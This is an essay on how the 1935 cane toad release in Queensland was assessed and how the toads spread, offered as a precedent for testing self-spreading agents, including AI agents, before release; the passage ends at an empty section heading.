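# The cane toad release in Australia as a precedent for testing self-spreading agents, including AI agents, before release

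## How living control agents are tested before release

Biological control uses a living organism or a virus to reduce the numbers of a pest. This control agent usually multiplies and spreads without further human help once released. Researchers can first test it in a laboratory, a cage or a small patch of open ground, but they must then judge whether such a small trial predicts what the agent will do across a continent. Developers of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools and little supervision) now face a similar question when they test these systems in isolated environments before putting them to real use.

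The cane toad is the best-known failure of biological control. In 1935 Reg Mungomery, a Queensland government entomologist, brought toads from Hawaii and released them in the state's north to eat beetles whose grubs feed on sugar cane roots. According to The Conversation, the sugar industry, the national science body and the prime minister all backed the import after encouraging reports from Caribbean cane fields. Walter Froggatt, a retired entomologist, warned publicly that the toad might become as great a pest as the rabbit, and his peers rebuked him. The toads did not control the main beetle pest. They spread across northern Australia, poisoning native animals that tried to eat them, and nobody has been able to remove them.

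### How a control agent differs from a pesticide

A farmer can choose the dose, the boundary and the last day of treatment when spraying a field, but only the starting number when releasing an agent that breeds.

The starting number soon matters very little as a population multiplies. In early 1925 Australian entomologists imported 2,750 eggs of *Cactoblastis cactorum*, an Argentine moth whose caterpillars tunnel through prickly pear cactus. A. P. Dodd, one of the programme's leading entomologists, reported in his address *The Conquest of Prickly Pear* (1941) that there were 100,000 eggs by October and 2,540,000 by the next March. The stock grew about 36-fold in one generation and 25-fold in the next. These were caged moths with plenty of food, so the figures probably overstate how fast the insect could multiply outdoors. Any such error compounds. If a trial overstates multiplication per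 generation by 10%, it will overstate the population nearly sevenfold after twenty generations (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7), which is ten years for this moth, unless the food runs out first.

A living control agent spreads across property boundaries, so it can affect landowners who object to it, a problem that a herbicide doesn't raise as long as it stays on the sprayer's land. In 1980 beekeepers and others who valued *Echium plantagineum*, a pasture weed known in Australia as Paterson's curse, went to the High Court over a plan to control it with imported insects. According to Cullen, Palmer and Sheppard (2023), in *Biological control of weeds in Australia*, the case showed that one landowner could halt a national programme by proving unlawful interference with the use of land, even if only on that owner's property. Parliament passed a Biological Control Act in 1984 to resolve the problem.

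A living control agent can also keep working after people stop releasing it. In the early 1930s *Cactoblastis* ran out of cactus to eat and starved in enormous numbers, and the cactus grew back. The moth then recovered and had the regrowth under control by 1935. Dodd reported that it did not need to be redistributed, although officials did put out some further, much smaller batches of eggs in those years. This persistence is what makes a useful agent attractive, but it also means that closing the breeding station does not stop a harmful one, and removing it from everywhere it has reached may be impossible.

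### Four questions for a trial

A pre-release trial is any test made before general release. It may ask one of four things, and a good answer to one of them can be poor evidence on the others:

1. Does the agent attack the pest?
2. What else does it harm?
3. Will it establish, that is, form a breeding population that lasts?
4. How far and how fast will it spread?

It is much easier to learn in a cage whether an agent will attack a pest than whether it will attack enough of them outdoors to matter. Cullen and colleagues describe a rust fungus that Australian researchers tried against rubber vine, a tropical weed. Strains collected from two related plants performed alike in the laboratory, but only those from one of the plants worked in the field. Australian programmes have released 288 species of agent against weeds; 196 established, and 101 produced partial or complete control. Presumably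 nearly all of them would attack their weed in a cage, so an agent that passed that test had about a one in three chance of providing useful control.

Researchers long relied on the starvation test to check whether an insect would harm other species. They confined the insect with a plant and watched whether it fed. Harris and Zwölfer (1968), in *Screening of Phytophagous Insects for Biological Control of Weeds*, considered the test inadequate because it tends to raise false alarms about the plants tested and gives little information about the rest. A hungry specialist on the wrong plant normally wanders off to look for the right one. In a petri dish it cannot leave, so it nibbles, and it may go on to feed on almost anything that lacks a repellent substance, often including lettuce and peas. According to *Successes We May Not Have Had*, a review of weed-control agents in the United States,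 insects consistently attack a narrower range of plants in the field, where they can choose, than in confinement. As for untested plants, an insect's refusal of one plant does not show that the rest of that plant's family is safe, and testing every desirable plant is impracticable.

A control agent can harm species that it does not eat or infect. Van Driesche and Hoddle (1997), in *Should arthropod parasitoids and predators be subject to host range testing*, describe a virus that killed rabbits in Britain. With fewer rabbits grazing, the vegetation changed, which may have contributed to the decline of a rare butterfly that depends on an ant sensitive to plant height. Testing which animals the virus infects would not have revealed this risk.

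Testing whether an agent can establish itself has to be done outdoors, because a cage usually excludes the weather, the seasons and the agent's enemies. *Prickly Pear*, a 1933 newspaper report in the Papers Past archive, described a midge that destroys prickly pear seeds. In the United States the adults emerged in March, in time for the flower buds, but in Australia the cactus flowered in September and October. Entomologists had to shorten the insect's yearly cycle to six or seven months before it would lay in Australian buds. A field trial, which is a test in the open or in a field enclosure that is limited in area and time, can reveal such a mismatch, but only for one site and one run of seasons. If the agent is free to breed and move, nothing guarantees that the trial will stay within its limits.

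Spread is the hardest of the four to test. A cage trial can show things such as how fast the animal breeds, and a fenced field can show how far it moves in a night. But testing how an agent crosses a hundred kilometres of country means letting it do so, which amounts to releasing it. Even then, one crossing would not be enough to predict the next, because any invasion in nature is a single outcome of a random process, as Melbourne and Hastings (2011) point out in *Randomness and uncertainty in spatial spread*. They ran many small invasions of flour beetles in the laboratory and found that spread rates varied widely between runs. Laboratory boxes are very different from a continent, but real landscapes add variation that the boxes lacked. Melbourne expects ecological forecasts to become more like weather forecasts, with a stated range of probability rather than certainty, according to UC Davis'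 *Bugs in Boxes Shed Light on Biological Invasions*.

Every forecast from a trial also depends on transfer, the assumption that a result from the test setting will hold in the release setting. Suppose a grower puts ladybirds in a closed greenhouse, sees them clear the roses of aphids within a week, and concludes that they will do the same for an orchard. Outdoors, the ladybirds fly away as soon as aphids become scarce, and the last third of the aphids survive and breed. The greenhouse result was accurate, but the grower had overlooked that the glass kept the ladybirds from leaving.

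### *Cactoblastis* and the prickly pear

Testing was far from routine when the toads arrived. Undark's *Is It Time for a New Era in Invasive Species Control?* (2025) describes an early success of biological control. In 1888 the American entomologist Albert Koebele found a beetle in Australia that preyed on cottony cushion scale, an insect then ruining California's citrus. Releases began the following April, and the infestation was over by the end of the year. Testing and permits for a single agent in the United States can now take between three and 15 years. The Conversation reports that in the decades after Koebele's success, it was common practice to release foreign agents untested.

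The campaign against prickly pear was more careful than the cane toad release. Settlers had planted the American cactus for hedges, and by 1925 it had infested at least 60 million acres (24 million hectares) of Queensland and New South Wales, about half of it densely. Poisoning a stand cost more than the land was worth. In 1920 the national government and the two states set up a Prickly Pear Board, whose entomologists searched the Americas for seventeen years and found about 150 kinds of insect that fed only on cacti.

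According to Dodd, the Board's staff studied how fast each promising insect bred and how badly it injured the cactus, then ran starvation tests with many crops and other plants of economic value. They rejected any insect that could breed on one of these plants, even if it ate only prickly pear in the wild. By Harris and Zwölfer's reasoning, this rule must have excluded some harmless species, but the Board had reason to be cautious. The 1933 newspaper report noted that one candidate also attacked roses and that others threatened crops, fruit and timber. Twelve of the roughly fifty kinds that the Board shipped to Australia became established. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Prickly pear eradication*, *Cactoblastis* went through breeding and feeding tests at a station in Chinchilla, Queensland, before its release.

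The tests left out native plants, which was a large gap. According to Cullen and colleagues, Australian researchers considered only economically important species for many years and first turned to native ones in the 1970s. The omission did little damage with *Cactoblastis*, but this was due more to botany than to the testing. Cacti are native to the Americas and, as Dodd observed, have no close relatives among other plant families, so the moth met no native Australian plant that resembled its food.

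*Host Range Testing of a Previously Tested Agent* argues that an insect that eats only one kind of host will keep to it in any environment and needs no second round of tests in a new country. It names the moth *Cactoblastis* as a possible exception for countries where cacti are important. The moth eats much the same kinds of plants in a new country, but people there may want to keep them. In 1957 people introduced it to the Caribbean, where prickly pears are native. It attacked the local species and later reached North America, where it now threatens wild and cultivated cacti.

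The Board released the moth in Australia in stages, starting with trial releases in February and March 1926. By the end of 1927 staff had put out nine million eggs at selected places, and the moth's increase there persuaded them that it worked. They distributed three billion more between 1928 and 1930. In August 1932 Dodd drove along the Moonie River and found that nine-tenths of the cactus had collapsed on a 150-mile stretch where the moth had been sparse and done no damage two years earlier. The last big stand in Queensland collapsed in 1933.

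The early releases were a fair test of whether the moths could establish themselves and attack the cactus, since free-living moths bred and killed cactus under Australian conditions before the Board committed to the full campaign. But the releases were probably irreversible from the first weeks, because moths at the selected places could already breed and fly. The episode is weak evidence of how well the moths spread unaided. Lorries carried the eggs along every passable road, so how fast they spread reflects the distribution campaign as much as the insect.

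The Board had hoped that several insects together might partly control the cactus, and Dodd admitted that no one expected a single species to destroy so much of it. Cullen and colleagues write that *Cactoblastis* was simply one of 19 species released, and they found no serious attempt to predict which would be most effective. Some researchers now give more of the credit to a cochineal insect, though Cullen and colleagues still rate the moth as the more important agent in most areas. The feeding tests had kept dangerous insects out, but they did not show which of the safe ones would transform 24 million hectares. An agent can also exceed expectations in unwelcome ways.

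The moth's success strengthened the belief that biological control would also solve the sugar industry's beetle problem, according to The Conversation. Mungomery knew the wider record was poor. In 1934, a year before he imported the toads, he wrote that the path to success was "strewn with the remains of optimistic attempts which have ended in abject failure" (quoted in Shine and Phillips, 2014, *Unwelcome and unpredictable*).

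The moth was also a weak precedent for a toad, because it eats one group of plants, while a toad eats most small animals it can catch and swallow. Van Driesche and Hoddle found that specialists who released insects against other insects had used diet tests much less than those who worked on weeds. They usually checked little more than whether the agent attacked the pest and would not destroy other useful agents. Predators are also harder to screen. Related plants tend to share their chemistry, so a leaf-eating insect that refuses several members of a family will probably refuse the rest. Most predators take whatever prey of a suitable size and taste lives in their habitat, so seeing one ignore a particular species tells a tester little about whether it will ignore that species' relatives.

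## What was tested before cane toads were released in Queensland

Queensland's case for the toad came almost entirely from Puerto Rico, where cane growers had a similar pest. White grubs, the larvae of May beetles, ate the roots of the cane. George Wolcott, an entomologist at the island's government experiment station, recalled in *The Changed Status of Some Insect Pests in Puerto Rico* (1933) nearly mature cane with so few roots left that the stalks sometimes fell at a touch. None of the chemicals or imported parasites that he and his colleagues had proposed was cheap or quick enough, so growers picked the insects by hand. *The Food of Rana catesbeiana Shaw in Puerto Rico*, a paper on bullfrogs by Pérez, reports that one large company on the south coast spent about $15,000 between 1919 and 1923 on collecting six million grubs and four million adult beetles.

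The directors of the island's two experiment stations imported giant toads from Barbados in 1920 and from Jamaica a few years later. By the early 1930s, toads were abundant in the lowlands and white grubs had become rare.

### Dexter's study of 300 toads

In 1931 Raquel Dexter collected 300 toads at 18 places in the cane-growing lowlands and examined their stomachs. She presented the results in San Juan in 1932, at a congress of the International Society of Sugar Cane Technologists. Wolcott summarised her figures in *What the Giant Surinam Toad, Bufo marinus L., Is Eating Now* (1937). By bulk, scarab beetles, the family that includes the May beetles, made up 43.3% of the food, millipedes about a quarter, weevils a sixth, and mole crickets, another serious pest, only a fortieth.

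The 43.3% overstates how much of the diet consisted of pests, because it includes scarabs that do not harm cane. One of these, a black beetle whose grubs live on decaying matter, alone accounted for 12.0%. In one paper Wolcott put May beetles at over a quarter of the food, and in another at nearly a third.

Dexter had shown that toads eat May beetles, but not that they eat enough of them to protect the cane. One of her results should also have worried anyone who planned to use toads against a different insect. About an eighth of the toads' food was *Diaprepes*, a weevil whose grubs bore into cane roots and whose adults feed on the leaves of trees. Wolcott remarked that such an insect might seem largely safe from toads, yet it was the third largest item in their diet. As far as he could judge, the weevils were still nearly as common as ever, so toads could evidently eat large numbers of a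 tree-feeding pest without controlling it.

Later readers concluded more from Dexter's study than a count of stomach contents can support. Pérez wrote that Dexter had shown that no other factor had done more than the toad to rescue the island's main crop. To show that, Dexter would have needed grub counts from fields with and without toads, or from the same fields before and after the toads arrived.

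Two people at the congress took the idea abroad. Cyril Pemberton, an entomologist for Hawaii's sugar planters, headed the panel at which Dexter read her paper. The Queensland Historical Atlas reports that he was impressed enough to take two cases of toads home. Arthur Bell, of Queensland's Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations, heard about the toads on the same visit and recommended them to his employers. Science News' *Giant Toad Kills Grubs; Saves Puerto Rican Sugar* (1934) is one example of how the result reached the public.

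### Wolcott's claim that toads had ended the grub problem

The better evidence for the toad came from the cane fields. In *The Present Status of White Grub Parasites in Puerto Rico* (November 1934), Wolcott held the toad "almost entirely responsible" for the grubs' decline from a major pest to a rarity. He pointed out that growers on the south coast could now ratoon their cane, or grow a new crop from the stubble of the last one. When grubs were abundant, they had eaten too many of the roots for that.

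In the same passage he admitted that growers had also changed their varieties of cane and that some other factors were different. The year before, he had written that growers were ploughing deeper and that the new canes had stronger root systems that developed faster. He called these factors minor but offered no measurements to support this. A cane with vigorous roots can lose some of them to grubs and still sprout again, so successful ratooning is only rough evidence of how many grubs are in the soil.

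Wolcott did make two comparisons that a change of cane does not easily explain. The first involved Puerta de Tierra, a built-up part of San Juan where he thought traffic and a shortage of pools had nearly eliminated the toads. He saw five times as many of the wasps that parasitise the harmless black beetle there in the summer of 1934 as at any point on the south coast, and he inferred that the beetle was thriving too. The second involved a luminous beetle known locally as the cucubano, which had become scarce in the lowlands since the toads arrived but seemed as common as ever in the mountains, where there were few toads. Neither comparison involves May beetles, and a city and a mountain differ from a cane field in many other ways. Still, they make it likely that toads were removing large insects wherever they were numerous.

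### How long the control lasted

In 1933 Wolcott would not predict whether the grubs were permanently gone. He explained that a predator that nearly wipes out its prey usually starves soon afterwards, and the prey recovers. He thought the toad might avoid starving for a long time because it ate so many other things.

In 1937 Wolcott reported that toads were much scarcer than a few years earlier, presumably because they had run out of food, though he conceded he had no statistics to prove it. To find out whether the survivors had changed their diet, he collected droppings, mostly from one lawn at the experiment station, and counted the insect remains. He concluded that the toads were feeding even more exclusively on the adults of white grubs, and that control was becoming "more effective and more permanent".

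That conclusion depended heavily on one batch of 58 pellets from a few days in late April 1936, which contained 201 May beetles. The other three batches from the lawn, 31 pellets in all, contained six. The toads were probably eating whatever was in season. The beetles were also hardly disappearing if toads could eat about 200 of them on a single lawn in those few days.

A few years later, in *The Seasonal Cycle of Insect Abundance in Puerto Rican Cane Fields*, Wolcott and Martorell described a settled balance between beetles and toads. During five years of visits to young cane, they recorded 13 cases in April and May in which beetles had stripped half the leaf from the shoots. Each time, droppings showed that toads had gathered at the outbreak, and they judged the damage temporary.

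By 1950 Wolcott had changed his mind. He published a reassessment that year, "The rise and fall of the white grub in Puerto Rico", and restated the story soon afterwards in *Biological Control of the Pustule Scale in Puerto Rico*. In the second paper he wrote that the toads had completely controlled white grubs in the coastal cane fields for 12 or 15 years, which left the toads so little to eat that millions starved. So few survived that the insects they had eaten could multiply again, and he now considered chemical insecticides unavoidable. Pérez had added other causes for the toads' decline, including droughts that dried up two important breeding lagoons, water beetles that ate the tadpoles, and farmers who killed toads because they thought toads ate chicks.

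The grubs' return is some of the best evidence that the toads had controlled them, since growers presumably did not go back to shallow ploughing and the old canes. It also means Queensland copied the scheme near its high point. Bell and his colleagues could not have known in 1935 that the control would fail, but they could have read Wolcott's 1933 warning that it might. Wolcott's *Control of the Soil-Inhabiting Grubs of Puerto Rico* reported in December 1950 that two pounds per acre of either of two new insecticides should control white grubs. He had written up those tests for that year's congress of the sugar technologists' society, which met in Queensland.

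### Greyback beetles spend little time on the ground

*Entomology in the service of the State* (Griggs 2005) describes considerable losses to Queensland growers and millers from periodic grub attacks between 1880 and 1950. The grubs belonged to as many as 13 species of native beetle, none of them the species that was a pest in Puerto Rico. The greyback was the most serious pest in the north.

Miller (2012), in *Toad Army Lands*, a collection of press reports from the State Library of Queensland, quotes a newspaper's account of the case made for the toad at the growers' annual conference. Supporters argued that the toad would tolerate the climate because it lived from Mexico to Argentina and from sea level to 6,000 feet, and that it had adapted well wherever people had introduced it. They also said that it would pose little risk to useful insects, which are mostly active by day, because it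 fed at night, and that there was no evidence it would do harm.

Dexter's results already cast doubt on the point about night feeding. The wasp that parasitises the black beetle made up 5.1% of the toads' food in Puerto Rico, and Wolcott observed it visiting flowers in the morning and at midday. Toads must have been finding the wasps at rest, or feeding later into the day than the Queensland argument assumed. The toad's tolerance of different climates and its record of adapting to new countries were equally good reasons to expect it to establish itself and to leave the cane fields, but the newspaper account presents them only as advantages.

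The more serious problem was that the greyback rarely came within reach of toads. In 1935, as the toads were arriving, the Rockhampton *Morning Bulletin* reported that the Puerto Rican beetle fed in trees at night and returned to the soil early each morning, so toads could catch it on the way out and on the way back. The greyback leaves the soil and stays in its feeding and resting trees for about 14 days before returning to the ground to lay eggs. Over a fortnight, the Puerto Rican beetle would pass through the toads' hunting ground about 28 times, compared with about twice for the greyback.

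The stomach contents of toads in Puerto Rico could not reveal this difference, because they only showed which insects the toads ate after meeting them. A toad may be as willing to eat a greyback as a May beetle but rarely encounter greybacks. Greybacks should have been compared with *Diaprepes*, the tree-feeding weevil that toads ate in large numbers without reducing its population.

The *Morning Bulletin* noted that the toad's success would depend on how long greybacks spent within its reach, but left the question to "further observation when the toad has established itself in numbers". By then the answer could no longer affect the decision to release the toad. The newspaper was still broadly hopeful and found no reason to think that the toad would prove undesirable.

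Nigel Turvey, who wrote a book on the toad's introduction, argues in The Conversation that Queensland's scientists had observed the relevant facts but ignored them. The newspaper report supports his claim that the facts were known, since its details about the greyback must have come from people who had studied the insect. By 1935 the Bureau's entomologists had worked on cane beetles for around 25 years.

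### The breeding pen at Meringa

On 1 June 1935 Reg Mungomery, the Bureau entomologist who brought the toads to Queensland, worked with Pemberton and another colleague to catch 51 male and 51 female toads on the suburban lawns of Honolulu. One male died on the three-week journey, and on 24 June the remaining 101 went into a pen at the Bureau's Meringa experimental farm, near Gordonvale in the far north of the state.

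Mungomery's junior colleague James Buzacott had built the pen while Mungomery was away. The Queensland Historical Atlas quotes his description of it as eight-sided, like a garden gazebo, with a roof of bird netting and a door designed to stop toads escaping. The floor was a sloping concrete pond with a fountain and water hyacinth. The toads laid eggs on 1 July, and the eggs hatched three days later. According to the Atlas, no one had bred the species in captivity before.

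The pen showed only whether imported toads would breed in it, and the main purpose of breeding them was to supply toads for distribution. Mungomery told the next sugar technologists' congress, in Brisbane that August, that captive breeding would save the labour of collecting young toads. He said it would also keep out the water beetles, snakes and birds that were sure to eat some of the eggs, tadpoles and toads. Excluding predators made sense for breeding, but it meant that survival in the pen was no guide to survival outside.

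Before the breeding trial had a result, the Bureau had already planned to release toads whether it succeeded or failed. The Timaru Herald's *Giant Toads* (1935), a telegraphed item from that March, reported that the stations would try to breed toads and then release the first generation in grub-infested areas. According to the account of the growers' conference, if the toads would not breed in captivity, staff would release the imported ones at a suitable place near Meringa.

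On 19 August 1935, 58 days after the parent toads reached Gordonvale, Mungomery and Buzacott released 2,400 of their young in the Little Mulgrave River and at other sites around the town. The oldest of the young could have hatched less than seven weeks earlier, so the entomologists had not yet seen a Queensland-bred toad grow up, let alone breed. The congress opened about a week after the release. Its overseas delegates toured Meringa and saw the toads in the pen on 13 September, more than three weeks after the first release.

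PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia*, a factsheet from an Australian pest-control research centre, quotes Griggs' conclusion that there is no evidence the Bureau tested whether the toads even ate cane beetles. This was unusual for the Bureau, which had run many laboratory and field trials of insecticides, soil fumigants, parasitic fungi and native insects, and had found most of them ineffective or too expensive. In a 1934 article on the poor record of biological control, Mungomery had warned that a false step could be disastrous. He did survey what the toads were eating in Queensland, but he published that work in 1936, when thousands were already loose.

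The missing feeding test, putting greybacks into Buzacott's pen, might not have helped much. The toads would probably have eaten them, as they ate similar beetles in Puerto Rico, but that result would have meant very little, because beetles under low netting can't spend a fortnight in the treetops as they do in the wild. A more useful trial would have run for a full beetle season in fenced cane fields near feeding trees, some with toads and some without, so that staff could then count the grubs in the roots. It would have taken about a year and a good deal of fencing.

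### Toads caged with hens

The Bureau's staff did test the toad on one other animal, the hen. Poultry keepers feared that hens would die from eating toads or drinking water that toads had fouled. Entomologists kept toads and hens in the same pen for long periods, and the hens came to no harm. Shine and Phillips list a 1938 report by Buzacott titled "Giant toads will not poison fowls", so this reassurance came about three years after the first release.

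The result seems to have been right, though limited in scope. Some seventy years later, Beckmann and Shine ran new experiments on the question, and in *The power of myth* they too describe the danger to chickens as a myth.

Officials applied the result of the hen test more broadly. In 1947 graziers in central Queensland complained that toads were spreading up the rivers into cattle country and polluting the water. The state's agriculture department replied by citing the test alongside assurances about water and livestock. But the test showed only that hens could live safely beside toads, perhaps because they never tried to swallow one or because they tolerated the poison. Neither reason would apply to native snakes and lizards that hunt frogs and mistake a toad for another frog, and such predators later proved to be the main victims.

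People at the time had hints that some animals were at risk. The three men in Honolulu had taken care to avoid the poison glands on the toads' backs. The department's own letter mentioned dogs that had died or fallen ill after holding a toad in the mouth. Early in 1947 Bell, by then the Bureau's director, praised the toad for considerably reducing the number of snakes, which were native predators. He said the toad generally died too when it killed a snake.

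### Froggatt's objection and the federal ban

On his way home from the Brisbane congress, Pemberton met his friend Walter Froggatt in Sydney and praised the release. Froggatt, the retired chief entomologist of New South Wales, was alarmed. He published a paper calling the toad "immune from enemies, omnivorous in its habits, and breeding all the year round", and he lobbied the federal health department to stop further releases.

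Froggatt had run no trial of his own and was reasoning from the toad's general biology. He was partly wrong about its enemies, as Mungomery's list of things that eat its eggs and tadpoles shows. His point about diet was stronger. Wolcott had also called the toad omnivorous, but he saw this as an advantage because a predator with many foods would not starve when the pest became scarce. Froggatt saw that such a predator would not need the pest at all, so it would not have to stay in the cane fields.

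Late in 1935 the federal Director-General of Health, J. H. L. Cumpston, banned further releases. His department had this power because quarantine then mainly concerned human health. The Bureau had already released toads, and by the end of November thousands of young toads were at large around Gordonvale and Innisfail.

Growers' organisations across Queensland protested, arguing that people had spent much time and money investigating the toad's habits, that it was likely to be effective, and that the federal authorities had not objected when the Bureau imported it. Frank Bulcock, the state's agriculture minister, supported them, as did the premier and newspapers in Brisbane and Sydney. Bulcock's case was probably similar to his defence of the toad in 1938, when he said that observers had watched the animal closely in its South American home and in Hawaii, and that an officer sent overseas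 to study it had found nothing objectionable.

According to Turvey, eminent scientists also criticised Froggatt, calling his views "decidedly pessimistic" and accusing him of "an incurable bias". One referred to "radical and biologically impossible apprehensions", although in Puerto Rico a few imported toads had multiplied to enormous numbers within about ten years.

Froggatt had only a forecast to set against his critics' example of a real success abroad. But that success involved beetles with different habits, and the growers' answer on the risk of harm was essentially that inquiries had found none. The ban could have given the Bureau time to find out more while the toads were still in a few districts. Prime Minister Joseph Lyons lifted it in September 1936, and that month Buzacott and his colleagues released thousands more toads around the Little Mulgrave. By 1937 people had released toads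 along about 1,200 kilometres of coast, from the Cairns district south to Maryborough.

### Official approval without a field trial

Modern accounts appear to disagree about how carefully anyone assessed the toad before its release. The National Museum of Australia states that nobody had studied the toad's potential impact on the environment, and that the Bureau had not established whether it would eat cane beetles. Turvey, using government documents he found in Brisbane, lists a published scientific paper, international peer review, and approval from the national science body, the quarantine authorities and the Commonwealth government.

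The museum's account of what was missing from the evidence is compatible with Turvey's account of how many respected people accepted it. The published paper was presumably Dexter's, which described what toads ate in Puerto Rico. Reviewers could judge whether her work was sound, but it was not a study of greybacks. Meeting the quarantine rules showed little about wildlife, since the rules did not focus on it. Each endorsement added authority to the same small body of foreign evidence.

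Turvey blames the consensus, which he thinks restricted free enquiry. He told Charles Darwin University that it is "too easy" to blame the people involved, who were doing jobs they were qualified to do. He is probably right that they were competent. It is less clear that the consensus stopped people from asking questions, because a provincial newspaper had printed the most important one in 1935. Queensland lacked anyone with both the power and the wish to insist on an answer before the release, though Cumpston had the power for less than a year.

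No limited field trial took place in Australia. The August 1935 release was small compared with what followed, but it had no fence, no comparison fields and no end date, and the toads could breed and move freely from the first night. The pause during the ban was the result of politics rather than a planned part of a test, and the toads already released remained in the wild throughout.

This makes the toad a weaker precedent than its fame suggests for judging whether small trials predict large releases, because Queensland never ran a good trial. It took a finding about beetles on one island, assumed the finding would hold for beetles in another country, checked that the toads would breed, and released them. The case is strong evidence that it is dangerous to make that kind of assumption, or to rely on a test whose result could not stop the release. A fenced trial in beetle season would probably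 have shown that toads caught few greybacks, which should have been enough to stop the project, but it would have revealed much less about how far toads would travel once free.

Even after the release, the Bureau did not settle whether the toad controlled cane beetles. In February 1947 Bell told a Brisbane newspaper that the toad had done very well against another cane pest, the beetle borer, but had not been of much use against cane beetles. After the graziers' complaint that April, the agriculture department wrote that toads had greatly improved the cane beetle situation. Mungomery's 1950 review of the Bureau's entomology did not mention the toad.

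Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown (2020), in *A famous failure*, point out that no one had evaluated the toad's effect on its original targets. They analysed sugar production and found no significant increase after the release. They suggest that toads may have reduced the beetles' predators, by eating ants and poisoning lizards, and allowed crop-eating rodents to increase. These effects could have outweighed the benefit of any beetles the toads ate. Sugar production depends on more than beetles, so this analysis, published 85 years after the release, measures the toad's effect on the greyback only indirectly.

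## How fast the toads spread and how the forecasts fared

Nobody counted beetles carefully after the release, but many people recorded where they saw toads. In *A Toad More Traveled*, Urban, Phillips and colleagues (2008) collected 1,911 dated records from museum specimens, postal surveys and field teams, and used them to map the edge of the toad's range for every year from 1935 to 2006. We can use that record to check forecasts made at various times about how fast toads would spread and where they would stop. Several were badly wrong, and scientists who could measure the toads' progress directly made one of the largest errors half a century after the release.

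### From the Queensland coast to the Kimberley

The many releases along the coast helped the toads spread, and by 1974 they occupied about 584,000 square kilometres of Queensland, roughly a third of the state. By 2006, according to Urban and colleagues, the toads' range covered 1.2 million square kilometres. It extended to Port Macquarie on the New South Wales coast, and to Darwin and Timber Creek in the Northern Territory.

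Toads advanced at very different rates in different directions, so the total area they occupied is a poor measure of their speed. The invasion front, the moving edge of that area, travelled 10 to 15 kilometres a year along the east coast at first. It sped up to as much as 30 kilometres a year along the Gulf of Carpentaria, and reached 60 as toads approached the western part of the Northern Territory. Meanwhile, the fronts heading inland from Mackay and south towards Sydney slowed down.

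To compare these fronts, Urban and colleagues fitted curves in which the distance from the first release area grows in proportion to time raised to some power. A power of 1 means a constant speed. The power was 1.63 for the north-western front, which got about three times as far in twice the time, and 0.66 for the southern front, which got only about 1.6 times as far.

More people were looking for toads in later years, which could make a steady front seem to speed up. Urban and colleagues checked for this and found that the range did not grow significantly more in years with more records. Their speed estimates come from a heavily smoothed map of arrival dates, so they are more accurate for whole regions than for single valleys.

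Toads reached Western Australia in 2009, according to the WA Government's *Bold bid to stop southward advance of cane toads to the Pilbara*. In May 2015 the Department of Parks and Wildlife's *WA Cane Toad Update* (2015) placed the front 100 kilometres west of Halls Creek, in the Kimberley region. By early November 2026 it was 107 kilometres east of the coastal town of Broome, the ecologist Judy Dunlop said in Perth radio station 6PR's *Simple plumbing fix to halt the WA cane toad invasion* (2026).

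The state's conservation department, DBCA, says the toads advance about 50 kilometres a year on average. They have moved towards Broome more slowly, at a little over 30 kilometres a year. Halls Creek is about 575 kilometres from Broome in a straight line, so the front covered roughly 370 kilometres in eleven and a half years.

### The constant-speed model

In 1985 W. J. Freeland and K. C. Martin published a study of how fast toads had been advancing across northern Australia. They forecast the toads' arrival farther west by assuming a constant pace, which would have brought them to the western Northern Territory in 2027. Urban and colleagues report that the toads got there in 2006, in about half the forecast time, so the front must have averaged about twice the assumed speed.

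Freeland and Martin had good theoretical reasons to expect a steady pace. R. A. Fisher had worked out the standard model of a spreading population in 1937, for an advantageous gene, and J. G. Skellam applied the idea to animals and plants in 1951. In this model the front moves at a constant speed:

c = 2√(rD)

Here c is the speed of the front, r is the rate at which a small population grows when it has plenty of room, and D measures how quickly random wandering scatters the animals. If an animal takes one step of length s in a random direction every period t, then D = s²/(4t).

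The formula comes from following the few animals just ahead of the main population, where crowding does not yet slow their breeding. Their density n changes because they scatter and multiply, so ∂n/∂t = D ∂²n/∂x² + rn. If n falls off exponentially ahead of the front, as e^(−k(x − ct)), where k is the steepness of the fall, then ck = Dk² + r, or c = Dk + r/k. The smallest possible value of c is 2√(rD), and a population that starts from a limited area settles to that speed. The speed then stays constant as long as r and D do not change.

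The speed of the front depends heavily on how far each toad travels in a night. Suppose r is 1 a year, so that a small population multiplies about 2.7 times annually, and every toad moves every night in a random direction. If each step is 10 metres, D is 25 square metres a night, or about 9,100 a year, and the front advances about 0.2 kilometres a year. If each step is 200 metres, the front advances about 3.8 kilometres a year. The growth rate is invented, but biologists have measured average daily movements close to both step lengths in real toads.

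Both figures are far below 55 or 60 kilometres a year, and faster breeding could not account for the difference. The front's speed is proportional to the length of the step but only to the square root of the growth rate, r. With 200-metre steps, r would have to be about 200 a year for the front to advance 55 kilometres a year, and no toad population could multiply that fast.

The direction of movement can account for much of the gap. A toad that picks a new direction at random each night will typically end the year about 19 steps from where it began, because the distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps (√365 ≈ 19), while a toad that never turns will end up 365 steps away, or 73 kilometres at 200 metres a night. Even if toads typically veer about 18 degrees to either side of the previous night's heading, D becomes about 39 times larger than with random turning, and the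 illustrative front speeds up from 3.8 to about 24 kilometres a year.

Toads at the invasion front follow the straightest paths and return to the same shelter least often, according to *The Cane Toad in Australia*, a set of slides on the invasion. Urban and colleagues cite tracking work in which adults at the northern front travelled up to 22 kilometres in a month.

A front can also move faster than the formula predicts if a few animals travel much farther than the rest. They can start new populations well ahead of the front. These populations grow and merge with the main range while sending out long-distance travelers of their own, so the invasion accelerates.

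The evidence that jumps drove the toads' acceleration is mixed. Field surveys during the wet season of 2004–05 found little sign of jumps at the Northern Territory front. In preliminary data, very long moves also stood out less from typical ones there than in old populations. A jump does little to spread the population if the toad arrives alone and cannot find a mate.

Vehicles and floods do carry toads ahead of the front, though. DBCA's *Don't take a toad up the road* warns that vehicles and boats can take them hundreds or thousands of kilometres, and some have reached Perth. In November 2026, The Queenslander's *Cane toad's removal a 'huge relief' for southern state* reported a hitchhiking toad in Adelaide. Floods carried toads as far as Derby, according to Wuth in *WA plan to stop spread of cane toads falters*.

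The constant-speed model has worked well for some animals, including muskrats in Europe and sea otters in California. It works less well when the environment changes along the way. Urban and colleagues cite the European green crab, whose speed of spread in California poorly predicted its speed in Maine and South Africa. Cane toads faced a similar change when they crossed from rainforest into savanna, and the toads themselves were also changing.

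### How the front selected faster toads

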